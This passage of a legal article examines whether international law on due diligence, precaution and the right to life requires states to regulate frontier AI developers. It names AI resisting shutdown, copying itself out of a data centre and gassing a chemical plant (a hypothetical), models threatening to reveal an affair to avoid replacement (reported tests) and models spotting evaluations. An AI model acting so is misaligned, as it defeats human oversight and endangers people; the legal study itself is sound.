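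*Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion concern harm to the environment, and the ICJ has not said that general custom requires states to prevent every other kind of serious harm. In a lecture summarised by the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2026), Ridings noted that the Court had placed the environmental duty within the no-harm principle of *Corfu Channel*, but had not expressly said whether a broader obligation protects the other rights and interests of states. In her view, this leaves the future direction of due diligence unsettled.

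### The dispute over cyberspace

States have come closest to discussing AI harm in their long debate over cyberattacks. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments agreed on a voluntary norm at the UN. It asks each state not to let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that the state knows to be internationally wrongful. UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about whether the norm is also legally binding, what conduct it requires, what a state must know and how serious the harm must be.

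Costa Rica has taken one of the broadest views. In its 2023 position paper on international law in cyberspace, it accepted that states have binding duties of due diligence and held that these cover non-physical as well as physical harm. The Dutch government told parliament in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in its own right and that a breach does not require physical damage. Germany and Japan also accept that a duty of due diligence applies to cyber operations.

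Several states doubt or deny that customary international law imposes a due diligence duty in cyberspace. In a 2021 submission to the UN, the United States said it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to make due diligence a general obligation under international law. The United Kingdom argued in the same collection of national views that state practice did not yet support a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, reached much the same conclusion in a December 2020 speech. New Zealand said that month that it was not yet convinced such a rule existed, and that any such duty should apply only when a state actually knows of the harmful activity.

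The disagreement persisted in later UN talks. Digital Watch reported that, near the end of a five-year negotiation on cyber security, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed with how little the draft text reflected their discussions of due diligence. But a state can want more discussion of a rule without accepting that it is already binding, so these complaints do not settle the matter in Costa Rica's favour.

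The American position matters most for AI because so many frontier developers are American. The United States doubted that due diligence is a general obligation, in cyberspace or elsewhere, and that doubt, if correct, would also undermine a claim about AI based on *Corfu Channel*. The United States might qualify as a persistent objector to a cyber duty that is still forming, since its objection is on the record and concerns a legal rule. Persistent objector status would not help it if *Corfu Channel* already states a general customary rule that covers cyberspace.

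Even if Costa Rica is right about the kinds of harm, the cyber duty may have little to do with training a model. In 2021 another UN group of government experts said that a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to stop a wrongful act once it knows, or has been notified in good faith, that someone is carrying out the act from or through its territory. The group did not require states to monitor everything on their networks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by independent experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre, likewise did not accept a general duty to take preventive measures against future operations.

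If L's finished system were breaking into State B's hospitals, and State B told State A, a cyber duty of this kind would oblige State A to act. It would require much less of State A a year earlier, while L was training the system. For that period, State B needs the environmental version of the duty, which requires states to assess and regulate an activity before anything has gone wrong. But states accept this preventive duty mainly for pollution, and they discuss digital harm mostly in terms of stopping an attack already under way.

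### The Commission's project on due diligence

The International Law Commission might eventually bring these two lines of law together. The first report by Ridings, its Special Rapporteur on due diligence, surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards but proposes no rules. According to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), she introduced the report on 29 June and summed up the members' debate on 7 July. The Commission adopted its own account of the debate three weeks later.

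Ridings told the European lawyers in 2025 that the main problem was whether due diligence is an obligation in itself or only a standard. Some state practice, especially on cyberspace, treats due diligence in the *Corfu Channel* sense as an obligation in itself. By the early 2000s, most scholars preferred to see it only as a standard. The climate opinion used it as a standard, though several states had argued in those proceedings that it was a norm of its own.

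In the July debate, Oyarzábal explained that the more ambitious of these states wanted to drop the requirement that harm be significant, extend the duty beyond the environment, and treat the prevention of environmental harm as one part of it. He did not endorse their view, and he warned that the Commission would have to explain how so broad a duty could coexist with its own Articles on Prevention.

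If the Commission decides that due diligence is a free-standing obligation, State B's case would be much simpler to state. It could argue that State A must take reasonable care that L does not violate State B's rights, whether through toxic gas or through an attack on its computers. The environmental and physical limits would no longer matter much. But State B would still have to identify a right. Ridings has asked which specific rights would trigger the duty, and the answer for AI is not obvious. State B surely has a right not to have its power grid wrecked by foreign systems, but it has no general right to keep its share of the world economy.

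If due diligence is only a standard, State B must attach it to a primary rule. It could use the duty to prevent environmental harm if L's work threatened the environment, and the Biological Weapons Convention if L's models helped people make pathogens. Much of what worries State B would fall outside these rules, including the possibility that people lose control of their institutions to AI systems without any explosion or epidemic.

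State B could still succeed under this second answer. Oyarzábal favours an arrangement in which the due diligence standard rests on a broad no-harm rule. If that rule covers more than pollution, State B has the primary obligation it needs. The scope of the no-harm rule therefore matters more to State B than whether lawyers call due diligence a standard or an obligation.

The Commission may find a general rule difficult to write. Members are tempted to use environmental law as a template because it has the most developed procedures, but Oyarzábal fears that applying it to other fields could distort it. An impact assessment for a pulp mill can start from measurements of the river and known properties of the effluent. But evaluators of a new AI model may not know which abilities to test for, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. French and Stephens (2014) set out in *ILA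 Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* to discover how much the different fields have in common. According to Oyarzábal, the International Law Association discontinued the study group because it lacked a workable method for comparing them.

Ridings has confined her project to the obligations of states, but Oyarzábal doubts that the Commission can clearly separate these from companies' own obligations. The two are closely connected in frontier AI, because developers write most of the safety tests and hold most of the evidence. A government that merely accepts their assurances would probably not be showing the vigilance that *Pulp Mills* requires.

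The Commission has not yet drafted any provisions, and even a finished text would not bind states by itself. The next step is a second report. Ridings says on the *International Law Commission* page of her website that states have been asked for examples of their practice for that report. A government in State B's position could reply that it regards the duty as covering frontier AI and describe how it regulates its own developers. If the governments that signed the 2026 appeals did the same, they would be making a claim about existing law.

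## Whether a risk is enough, before any harm and without proof

Even if the duty to prevent harm covers AI, Company L's systems have hurt nobody in State B, and experts disagree about whether later ones will. State A would argue that it cannot have breached a duty to prevent harm when there is no harm, and that it does not have to act on a danger nobody has proved.

### Article 14(3) and the Genocide judgment

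State A's argument about timing relies on Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under that article, the breach of an obligation to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event continues.

Roberto Ago had proposed a more explicit rule. Under his draft Article 23, which appears in United Nations records from 1978, a state committed a breach only if it failed to take preventive measures and the event then occurred. The final text specifies only when the breach occurs. State B could argue that the Commission had stopped ruling out a breach before the event, but this argument is weak. If the breach occurs when the event occurs, it is hard to see how there could be a breach without the event.

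The ICJ applied Article 14(3) in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide. It held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if someone actually commits genocide. The duty to act arises earlier, as soon as the state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. So Serbia had to act before the killings began, but it would not have breached its duty if it had done nothing and no genocide had followed. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, adds that under the judgment only manifest failures make a state responsible.

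This precedent is a problem for State B because the Court described the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, which is also what State B says State A owes. State B therefore cannot avoid Article 14(3) merely by arguing that due diligence requires effort, not results.

State B's best answer is that Article 14(3) covers duties to prevent "a given event", not duties to regulate a dangerous activity. In the general commentary to *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, the Commission explained that prevention deals with the phase before harm occurs, when states authorise and regulate the activity. A state that must require permits for explosives factories breaches that duty by letting people open them without permits, even if no factory explodes.

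### Breach without harm in the climate opinion

The ICJ came closer to this view in its July 2025 climate opinion. It held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies when there is a risk of such harm, even if none has occurred yet. The Court said that a state could commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action to protect the climate, including by failing to carry out an environmental impact assessment. A missing assessment does not cause harm by itself, so the example makes sense only if a state can be in breach without having caused harm.

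The Court added that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". Causation matters when the injured state wants reparation. But a state that is in breach must stop, and may have to promise not to repeat the breach, even if the breach has caused no harm. These duties would suit State B, which wants State A to restrain L and has no damage to claim for.

Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, concludes that harm is not an element of the breach, so a state can be responsible as soon as its measures fall short of what the risk requires. She acknowledges that the Court's earlier cases seemed to require harm. In *Pulp Mills*, and in a 2015 judgment on a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River, the Court found that a state had neglected a procedural step, but it would not find a breach of the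 substantive duty without proof of harm. Brunnée thinks the Court now wants to stop separating the procedural and substantive duties in this way, so that failing to assess a risk could itself breach the duty to prevent harm.

She is probably right, though the opinion is less explicit than she suggests. She combines the Court's sentence about failing to protect the climate with the words "whether the act causes harm or not", which come six paragraphs later in a general statement about state responsibility. An act can generally be wrongful without causing harm, but a particular obligation can make harm a condition of breach. Between the two passages, the Court described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system". States had also disagreed about when a breach begins, with some citing Article 14, and the Court left that question for individual cases. It did not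 need to decide a case involving only risk, because it found that emissions were already causing significant harm.

State B would still have the better argument. The climate opinion is more recent than the Genocide judgment and deals with the duty State B is invoking. A duty to assess a project before it starts would also make little sense if nobody could complain of a breach until after an accident.

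### Geoengineering before anyone deploys it

Solar geoengineering raises the same problem of timing. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cool the planet, but it could also disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer. No state has deployed it, no treaty deals with it specifically, and one country could impose the risks on all the others.

In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, published two months before the climate opinion, Sulyok (2025) examined how the duty to prevent harm applies to this technology. On the strictest of the three readings she considers, states may not develop a technology that would cause significant harm across borders, or at a minimum may not deploy it until they can exclude such harm with certainty. A more moderate reading permits the technology with safeguards, such as prior assessment and full disclosure. The most lenient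 lets states go ahead as long as they try to limit the side effects.

Sulyok rejects the lenient reading, partly because the ICJ held in the *Genocide* case that a state cannot meet a duty to prevent something while actively taking part in it. She also cites Judges Simma and Al-Khasawneh, who argued in their *Pulp Mills* dissent that a preventive approach is especially important when the harm is irreversible. She thinks there are strong arguments that deploying solar geoengineering would already be unlawful. But she concedes that no court had yet found a breach of the duty where there was no material harm. The climate opinion did not change that, because it was only advisory.

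The strict reading fits geoengineering better than AI. The sprayed particles would affect other countries even if everything went as planned, and the UN's climate scientists are highly confident that suddenly stopping the spraying would cause harm. L does not intend its systems to enter State B without permission, and experts disagree about whether they ever would.

Sulyok also leaves open whether research requires as much care as deployment. In geoengineering, a government can make a fairly sensible distinction between them, because a test with a few kilograms of particles is too small to change the weather. The distinction is less useful for AI if, as some critics fear, a sufficiently capable system could escape while L was still testing it.

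### The breach on a calendar

Suppose that on 10 January 2028 State A's own AI institute warns the government that the model L plans to train that summer might resist its operators and be hard to shut down. State A does nothing. L starts training on 1 June without any independent assessment, finishes on 1 December and releases the model on 1 February 2029. On 15 March 2029 the model copies itself out of L's data centre, takes control of a chemical plant in State B and releases toxic gas for three days.

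| Reading of the duty | When the breach begins | If the model never escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(3), as the ICJ applied it to genocide | 15 March 2029, when the gas release starts | State A has breached nothing |
| The ICJ's approach in *Pulp Mills* | 1 June 2028 for the missing assessment, but only 15 March 2029 for the failure to prevent harm | State A has breached only the procedural duty |
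| Brunnée | By 1 June 2028, when training starts without adequate measures | State A is still in breach |
| Sulyok's strictest reading | 1 June 2028 if the duty covers development, otherwise 1 February 2029 | State A is still in breach |

On the first reading, State A has a duty to act from 10 January 2028, but State B cannot allege a breach for another fourteen months. On Brunnée's reading, State A could have complied by ordering a serious assessment and imposing suitable safeguards, and would then not be in breach even if the model had still escaped. On the strictest reading, safeguards would be enough only if they ruled out the harm.

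### Whether precaution obliges states to regulate AI

On Brunnée's reading, State B no longer has to wait for the gas release, but it still has to show a risk that State A should have acted on. Druzin and colleagues rely here on the precautionary principle. They distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers whose likelihood is unclear, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They place human extinction from AI among the disputed dangers and argue that states must act on it anyway.

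The best-known version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Druzin and colleagues first have to extend precaution beyond the environment. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, to the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety, and to European Union courts that have applied precaution to public health. They also argue that precaution was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at its centre. They infer from these sources a general principle of international law that also covers technology.

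They then argue that AI meets the threshold, because many leading experts fear irreversible damage and because proof may come too late. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 on behalf of small island states: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Finally, they have to show that precaution requires states to act, rather than merely allowing them to. Their best authority is a 2011 advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, about states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. The chamber held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

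The argument is weakest where it extends the precautionary principle beyond the environment. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation. In 2006 the WTO panel in *Biotech*, a dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified crops, observed that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a principle of general or customary international law, and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. Arie Trouwborst, who thinks that states must take precautions against serious environmental harm, concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment.

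Druzin and colleagues cite all three in their footnotes but do little to answer them. The WTO panel did not reject the principle, and its report is twenty years old. But the examples from chemicals, food and medicine mostly come from treaties and EU law, which bind only the states that accepted them. They show that states can adopt precaution for new subjects when they choose to, which states have not yet done for AI.

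The climate opinion gives State B a simpler argument. The ICJ agreed with the 2011 chamber that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, and said that, "where applicable", it guides states in working out how much care they owe. If precaution is already part of the duty to prevent harm, State B does not have to prove that precaution is a general principle. But precaution then applies only where that duty does, and the duty may not cover harm outside the environment.

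The late ICJ judge James Crawford described a weaker version of precaution, which justifies regulation but does not require it. The WTO's Appellate Body has similarly allowed a government to base health measures in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. This would help State A if it restricted L and a trading partner complained, but State B could not use it to force State A to restrict L.

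Other critics object to applying the precautionary principle to AI at all. John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that it could wipe out humanity, so governments should wait until they know more. In *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that a strong precautionary principle would forbid both regulation and inaction, because each carries risks. For example, delaying an AI system that would have found a new antibiotic could lead to deaths.

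Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. They add that "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration means achieving a goal as cheaply as possible, not that a measure's benefits must exceed its costs. This is a good answer to people who want to wait for proof, but it does not settle how many of AI's benefits a government must give up.

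### Who has to prove the danger

A state that alleges a fact before an international court normally has to prove it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that precaution should reverse this burden, requiring Uruguay to show that the mill was harmless. The ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting their river treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. However, the Court expected Uruguay to help by providing the evidence it had. State B could ask State A for L's test results on the same basis.

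Judge Christopher Weeramantry supported reversing the burden of proof in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear testing. He argued in dissent that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. L likewise knows far more about its models than State B does.

Druzin and colleagues would apply this reasoning to AI developers and keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are fully understood. They admit that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. This rule would also come close to a ban, since nobody fully understands today's models. Because it would apply when a product goes on sale, it would come too late for a system that escaped during testing.

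States have occasionally agreed in writing to reverse the burden of proof. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option to dump certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. The UN General Assembly went further in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, where it said that activities should not proceed if their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. But the Charter is not a treaty, and the United States voted against it.

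In its climate opinion, the Court said that a state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate with their members has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, wonders whether this signals a reversal of the burden of proof. Even if it does, State B could hardly use it, because there is no AI treaty whose members State A is refusing to cooperate with.

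### Weighing a small chance of a vast harm

Under the climate opinion, whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The more likely and severe the harm, the more care a state must take.

Suppose L's next training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and a chemical plant near the border has a 50 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people in State B. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them:

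- Training run: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths.
- Chemical plant: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 expected deaths.

The plant is fifty times as likely to kill anyone, but by this measure the training run is 160,000 times worse. The two would be equal only if the training run's chance of causing extinction fell to one in 16 million.

The ICJ said that probability and severity were among the factors to consider together, that applying the due diligence standard could be complex, and that the result should be "determined objectively". It did not tell states to multiply probability by severity, and international law has no formula for comparing the two risks. Both risks in the example would clearly be significant, so State A would have to act on both. It is much less certain which of them requires stricter measures. A judge more worried about the plant could cite the Court's statement that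 the standard is more demanding where generally recognised science shows that harm is highly probable, while a judge more worried about L could rely on the severity and irreversibility of extinction.

The two probabilities also rest on different evidence. Engineers can estimate the plant's from accidents at similar plants, but there is no comparable record for superintelligent systems, so the 1 per cent is someone's judgment. If another expert thought the chance was one in a million, the expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 8,000. Multiplying probability by deaths would therefore make State A's duty depend almost entirely on which expert the court believed. A court would more likely ask first whether there was a credible account of how the disaster could happen, as the German judges did with the particle collider, and only then require more of State A because of the disaster's scale.

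### What governments know in late 2026

State A's duty also depends on when it knew, or should have known, of the risk. The ICJ did not fix a date for climate change, but Foster reports that Judge Georg Nolte placed it in the second half of the 1980s, when the risks of emissions became generally understood.

A plausible starting date for AI is November 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. Six weeks earlier, according to Druzin and colleagues, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told the General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

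Both leading AI powers have since published more specific official assessments. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued a safety framework that listed the risk of AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. The American action plan of July 2025, though it aims to win the AI race, also states that people do not understand well how frontier systems work internally, which makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict.

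The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in February 2026, is AI's closest equivalent to the UN's climate assessments. They judged that the systems of the time could not yet irreversibly escape human control, but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation might miss a dangerous capability. In the Paris declaration of November 2026, six governments committed to managing the risk of losing control.

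Developers have published evidence of their own. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that, in simulated tests of 16 models from several companies, some of the models threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. In October 2025 the company assessed the risk that sabotage by its own models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible.

State A could quote these documents too. The tests were artificial, Anthropic thought the risk was very low, and the safety report's experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. So State B could not easily point to generally recognised evidence that a catastrophe is highly probable.

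But the evidence does amount to plausible indications of a risk, and the 2011 chamber required only that before a state had to take the risk into account. Like the Commission, the ICJ expects states to seek out the scientific information they need, so a government that has never examined the risk of losing control would struggle to show due diligence.

### Assessing, regulating and forbidding

State B could most easily establish that State A had a duty to assess the risk. In the climate opinion, the Court treated environmental impact assessments as one form of a more general duty to assess risks to the environment, though it left states considerable freedom over how to do so. State A could choose its own tests and experts for L's training run, but unsettled science would not excuse it from doing the assessment, because uncertainty is a reason to investigate.

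A duty to regulate is somewhat harder to establish, because it depends on what the assessment finds. If the risk is significant, State A needs rules it can enforce, as in *Pulp Mills*. A testing scheme that L could leave at any time would therefore probably not be enough.

Precaution has rarely led to an outright ban. In 2001 Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal cited "prudence and caution", but it only ordered the two countries to exchange information and work out how to deal with the risks. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution in a case about a Romanian gold mine that had spilled cyanide. It found Romania at fault for failing to assess the dangers properly and inform the public, even though the applicants had not proved their claim that the mine had made one of them ill.

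The tribunal was stricter in 1999, when Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan was catching extra southern bluefin tuna as an experiment. Scientists disagreed about whether the stock would recover, and the tribunal ordered each country not to fish experimentally unless the other two agreed or the catch counted towards its own quota. The order is a useful precedent for State B because the judges restrained an activity without resolving the scientific dispute. But a treaty required the three countries to conserve the fish, and all three agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history. State B has no such treaty, and State A does not accept that L has done any damage.

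State B would have a stronger case for a prohibition if State A's own experts reported that no known safeguard could control the system L was building. State A could then no longer rely on scientific uncertainty.

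## Whether the right to life obliges states to restrain AI companies

The duty to prevent harm protects states from one another, and states accept it mainly for environmental damage. Human rights law protects people, including from dangers that their own government tolerates, and the right to life covers many kinds of danger. If one of L's systems poisoned a family, the survivors would not have to prove environmental damage to rely on that right. No human rights treaty mentions superintelligence, rubbish tips or mudslides, but the European Court of Human Rights has held governments responsible for deaths from the last two.

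The two most relevant provisions are Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties, and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in 46 European states. Both protect every human being's right to life. They restrict what soldiers and police may do, but courts and monitoring bodies have also interpreted them as creating a positive obligation, meaning a duty to take active steps to protect life, even against private companies. Druzin and colleagues point out that companies have no binding obligations of their own under international human rights law, so a claim about L's work has to be made against State A.

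### From a rubbish tip to an AI laboratory

Druzin and colleagues begin with the ban on arbitrary killing. They reason that no goal could justify losing control of a technology that then wiped out humanity, so a state must reconsider its own AI programme if it cannot make it compatible with the right to life. This argument would matter if L were a national project, though State A would reply that a training run has killed nobody. L is a private firm and the ban does not bind it, so Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the state's positive obligation to protect life.

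The argument that the right to life obliges states to restrain AI companies starts from *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The comment interprets Article 6 of the Covenant. Under this interpretation, states must use due diligence to protect people from private persons and companies whose conduct is not attributable to the state. The duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate it even if nobody dies. The Committee expects governments to supervise private hospitals and transport companies continuously, and to prepare for massive cyberattacks on essential services. Its general comments are not binding, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant.

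In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights said that the duty to protect life applied to any activity, public or private, that could put lives at risk, and especially to dangerous industries. The case arose from a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul in April 1993. The waste buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life.

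*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that struck the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, after officials had ignored warnings to repair a dam and set up observation posts. The Court again found a violation. Druzin and colleagues seem right to infer that the threat need not come from a person or anything a person controls, so an AI system that had escaped control would qualify.

Budayeva also sets out what the duty requires for dangerous activities. A state must regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity" and oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people at risk. Druzin and colleagues add that the state must keep assessing the risk, and must investigate and prosecute the people responsible if an AI system attacks anyone. They leave the form of AI regulation to others. For L, the Budayeva requirements would lead to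 much the same measures as the duty to prevent harm, including licences and inspections.

### How close the danger has to be

It is harder to say how much evidence of danger a state needs before it must act. The strictest test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The European Court held that the police would have violated the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps. It found that the facts did not meet this test.

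L's work would not easily meet this test today. Druzin and colleagues consider the test too restrictive for large but uncertain dangers. They argue that the cases on dangerous activities apply a broader test, which covers threats that have not yet materialised.

They are partly right, because in those cases nobody had to identify the victims in advance. But in both *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* the disaster had already happened when the Court ruled. In *Öneryıldız* the Court also asked whether officials knew of a real and immediate risk to the people living near the tip, and found that they did. Druzin and colleagues mention a less helpful case in a footnote, *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station objected when the government renewed its licence. The Court held that they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. The case concerned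 the right to a fair hearing, but the residents' complaint was much like the one against L, since they feared a disaster that might never happen.

The European Court of Human Rights' more recent judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is more favourable to L's critics. It concerned the "Land of Fires", an area around Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants, where criminal groups, businesses and others had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The Court did not require proof that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, although Italy argued that nobody had proved this. It accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and held that scientific uncertainty about the effects on an individual did not remove the duty to protect. Investigating the risk was part of that duty, so a government could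 not avoid the duty by failing to study the danger.

According to Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court, this was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life, and it did so by applying standards on causation and due diligence from its cases on private and family life.

Warnings from foreign governments could also count against State A. In 2011 the US Navy told its personnel around Naples to take precautions, and the Court noted that the Navy had done so despite the limited information available from the Italian authorities. If other governments' AI institutes warned their citizens about L's models, State A would find it harder to explain why it had done nothing.

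The Court nevertheless found that the risk in Italy was imminent, because the applicants had lived for years amid continuing pollution they could not avoid. Doctors already knew that dioxins cause cancer, but it was uncertain whom the waste had harmed. Experts disagree, however, about whether superintelligence poses a danger at all. A specific warning, like the one from State A's own AI institute in the 2028 example, could change a court's view, because the danger would then have a known source and an approximate date.

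The Court also limited who may complain. In a 2024 climate case it had let an association of older Swiss women sue on behalf of people at risk, but in Cannavacciuolo it confined that exception to climate change and did not let the environmental associations sue. A campaign group against superintelligence would probably have to find individuals who could show that L's work endangered their own lives.

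### What the Committee decided about the Torres Strait

Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, to show that a threat to life need not be imminent. They do not mention that the Committee found Australia had not violated the right to life.

Indigenous people on four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that their homes would become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years without urgent action. In its 2022 decision, the Committee accepted that climate change can threaten the right to life, but held that the islanders had not shown a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical endangerment or extreme precarity. It reasoned that Australia was already building sea walls and still had time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them. The Committee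 did find that Australia had violated their rights to home, private life and family, and to their minority culture, partly because it had been slow to start the walls.

State A could likewise argue that superintelligence is years away and that it still has time to act. But Australia had also completed coastal works worth 15 million Australian dollars on one of the islands and scheduled work on the other three. State A would need to have its own safeguards under way, and nobody yet knows what safeguards would work against superintelligence. The sea also rises slowly enough for people to move, whereas a loss of control might leave no time to respond. The decision is therefore a weaker defence for a government that has not begun to prepare.

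Five members of the Committee disagreed with the majority on the right to life. One of them, Duncan Laki Muhumuza, thought that Australia had failed to prevent a foreseeable loss of life. *Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections* (Opinio Juris, 2022) criticizes the majority for taking an unnecessarily strict test from refugee cases, in which people facing deportation must prove a risk to their own lives. The criticism is fair, since the general comment refers more broadly to foreseeable threats. But a complaint about AI would still have to meet the majority's test.

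Another member, Carlos Gómez Martínez, would have found no violation. He wrote that no state acting alone could prevent climate change, so Australia had not violated the islanders' rights by failing to eliminate the danger. State A might argue similarly that if it stopped L, a foreign rival could build the system anyway. The European Court rejected a similar defence in the Swiss climate case, holding that each state must do its own part. The defence is somewhat stronger for AI, because stopping one developer may only change who builds superintelligence first, whereas every tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting reduces the harm a little. The defence is much weaker against a duty to supervise L, since a rival's recklessness does not make L's own systems safer.

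### Regulation without prohibition

Even when the right to life requires a state to act, the state usually chooses how. The Human Rights Committee asks for reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens. The European Court also gives governments wide latitude over priorities and resources, although in Budayeva it allowed more latitude for natural disasters than for dangers that people create. L's critics would rely on that distinction, because any danger from superintelligence would come from people choosing to build it.

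The Court's order in Cannavacciuolo was demanding. It gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. Most of the dumping was already illegal, and Italy had failed to deal with it properly. L's business, by contrast, is lawful, so a similar order against State A would more likely require it to assess and supervise L than to close L down.

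State A could also invoke the right to life in L's favour, by arguing that banning L's work could lead to deaths the work would have prevented. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that human rights bodies see AI as a way of protecting life as well as a threat to it. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and contain disease outbreaks.

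The UN Human Rights Committee has come closer to prohibiting development in its comments on weapons. In a 1984 comment, reproduced in its *General Comments and Recommendations*, it counted the design, testing and manufacture of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. In *General comment No. 36*, which replaced the 1984 comment, the Committee tells states to refrain from developing weapons of mass destruction, but adds that they must do so in accordance with their international obligations. A nuclear power can therefore argue that the passage adds nothing to its existing treaty obligations.

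The Committee also said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment "should not be developed and put into operation" unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. This passage is about weapons, so it does not fit L's general-purpose models unless State A turns them into weapons. L's critics might still want to apply it to superintelligence, because it covers development and leaves it to the developing state to show that the system is acceptable. However, the Committee wrote "should" here, where it elsewhere wrote "must".

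### People in other countries

State B cares mainly about its own population. Whether State A owes those people anything under human rights law depends on jurisdiction, the relationship between a state and a person that makes the state responsible for that person's rights. A state normally has jurisdiction over everyone on its territory, but courts disagree about how much further it extends.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broad view in a 2017 advisory opinion, which Colombia had requested because it was worried about large construction projects in the Caribbean. The Court said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the damage results from activities on its territory or under its control. The state only has to control the activity, not the victims. Druzin and colleagues think this test clearly covers AI development.

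The Human Rights Committee takes a similar approach in its general comment. A state must ensure that activities on its territory, including those of companies, are consistent with the right to life if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that the Committee looks at whether the state controls a person's enjoyment of the right, whereas the more usual test is whether it controls the person. That arguably widens the idea of jurisdiction. State B's citizens would say that State A controls their enjoyment of the right to life because it can decide whether L's most dangerous training runs go ahead.

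The European Court of Human Rights refused to go this far in April 2024, when it rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal that 33 European states were doing too little about climate change. According to the Court's press release, *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), Portugal had jurisdiction because the applicants lived there, but the Court found no grounds for extending the other states' jurisdiction to them. It feared that doing so would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The claim against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not first tried the Portuguese courts, according to University College Cork's *Agostinho v Portugal*.

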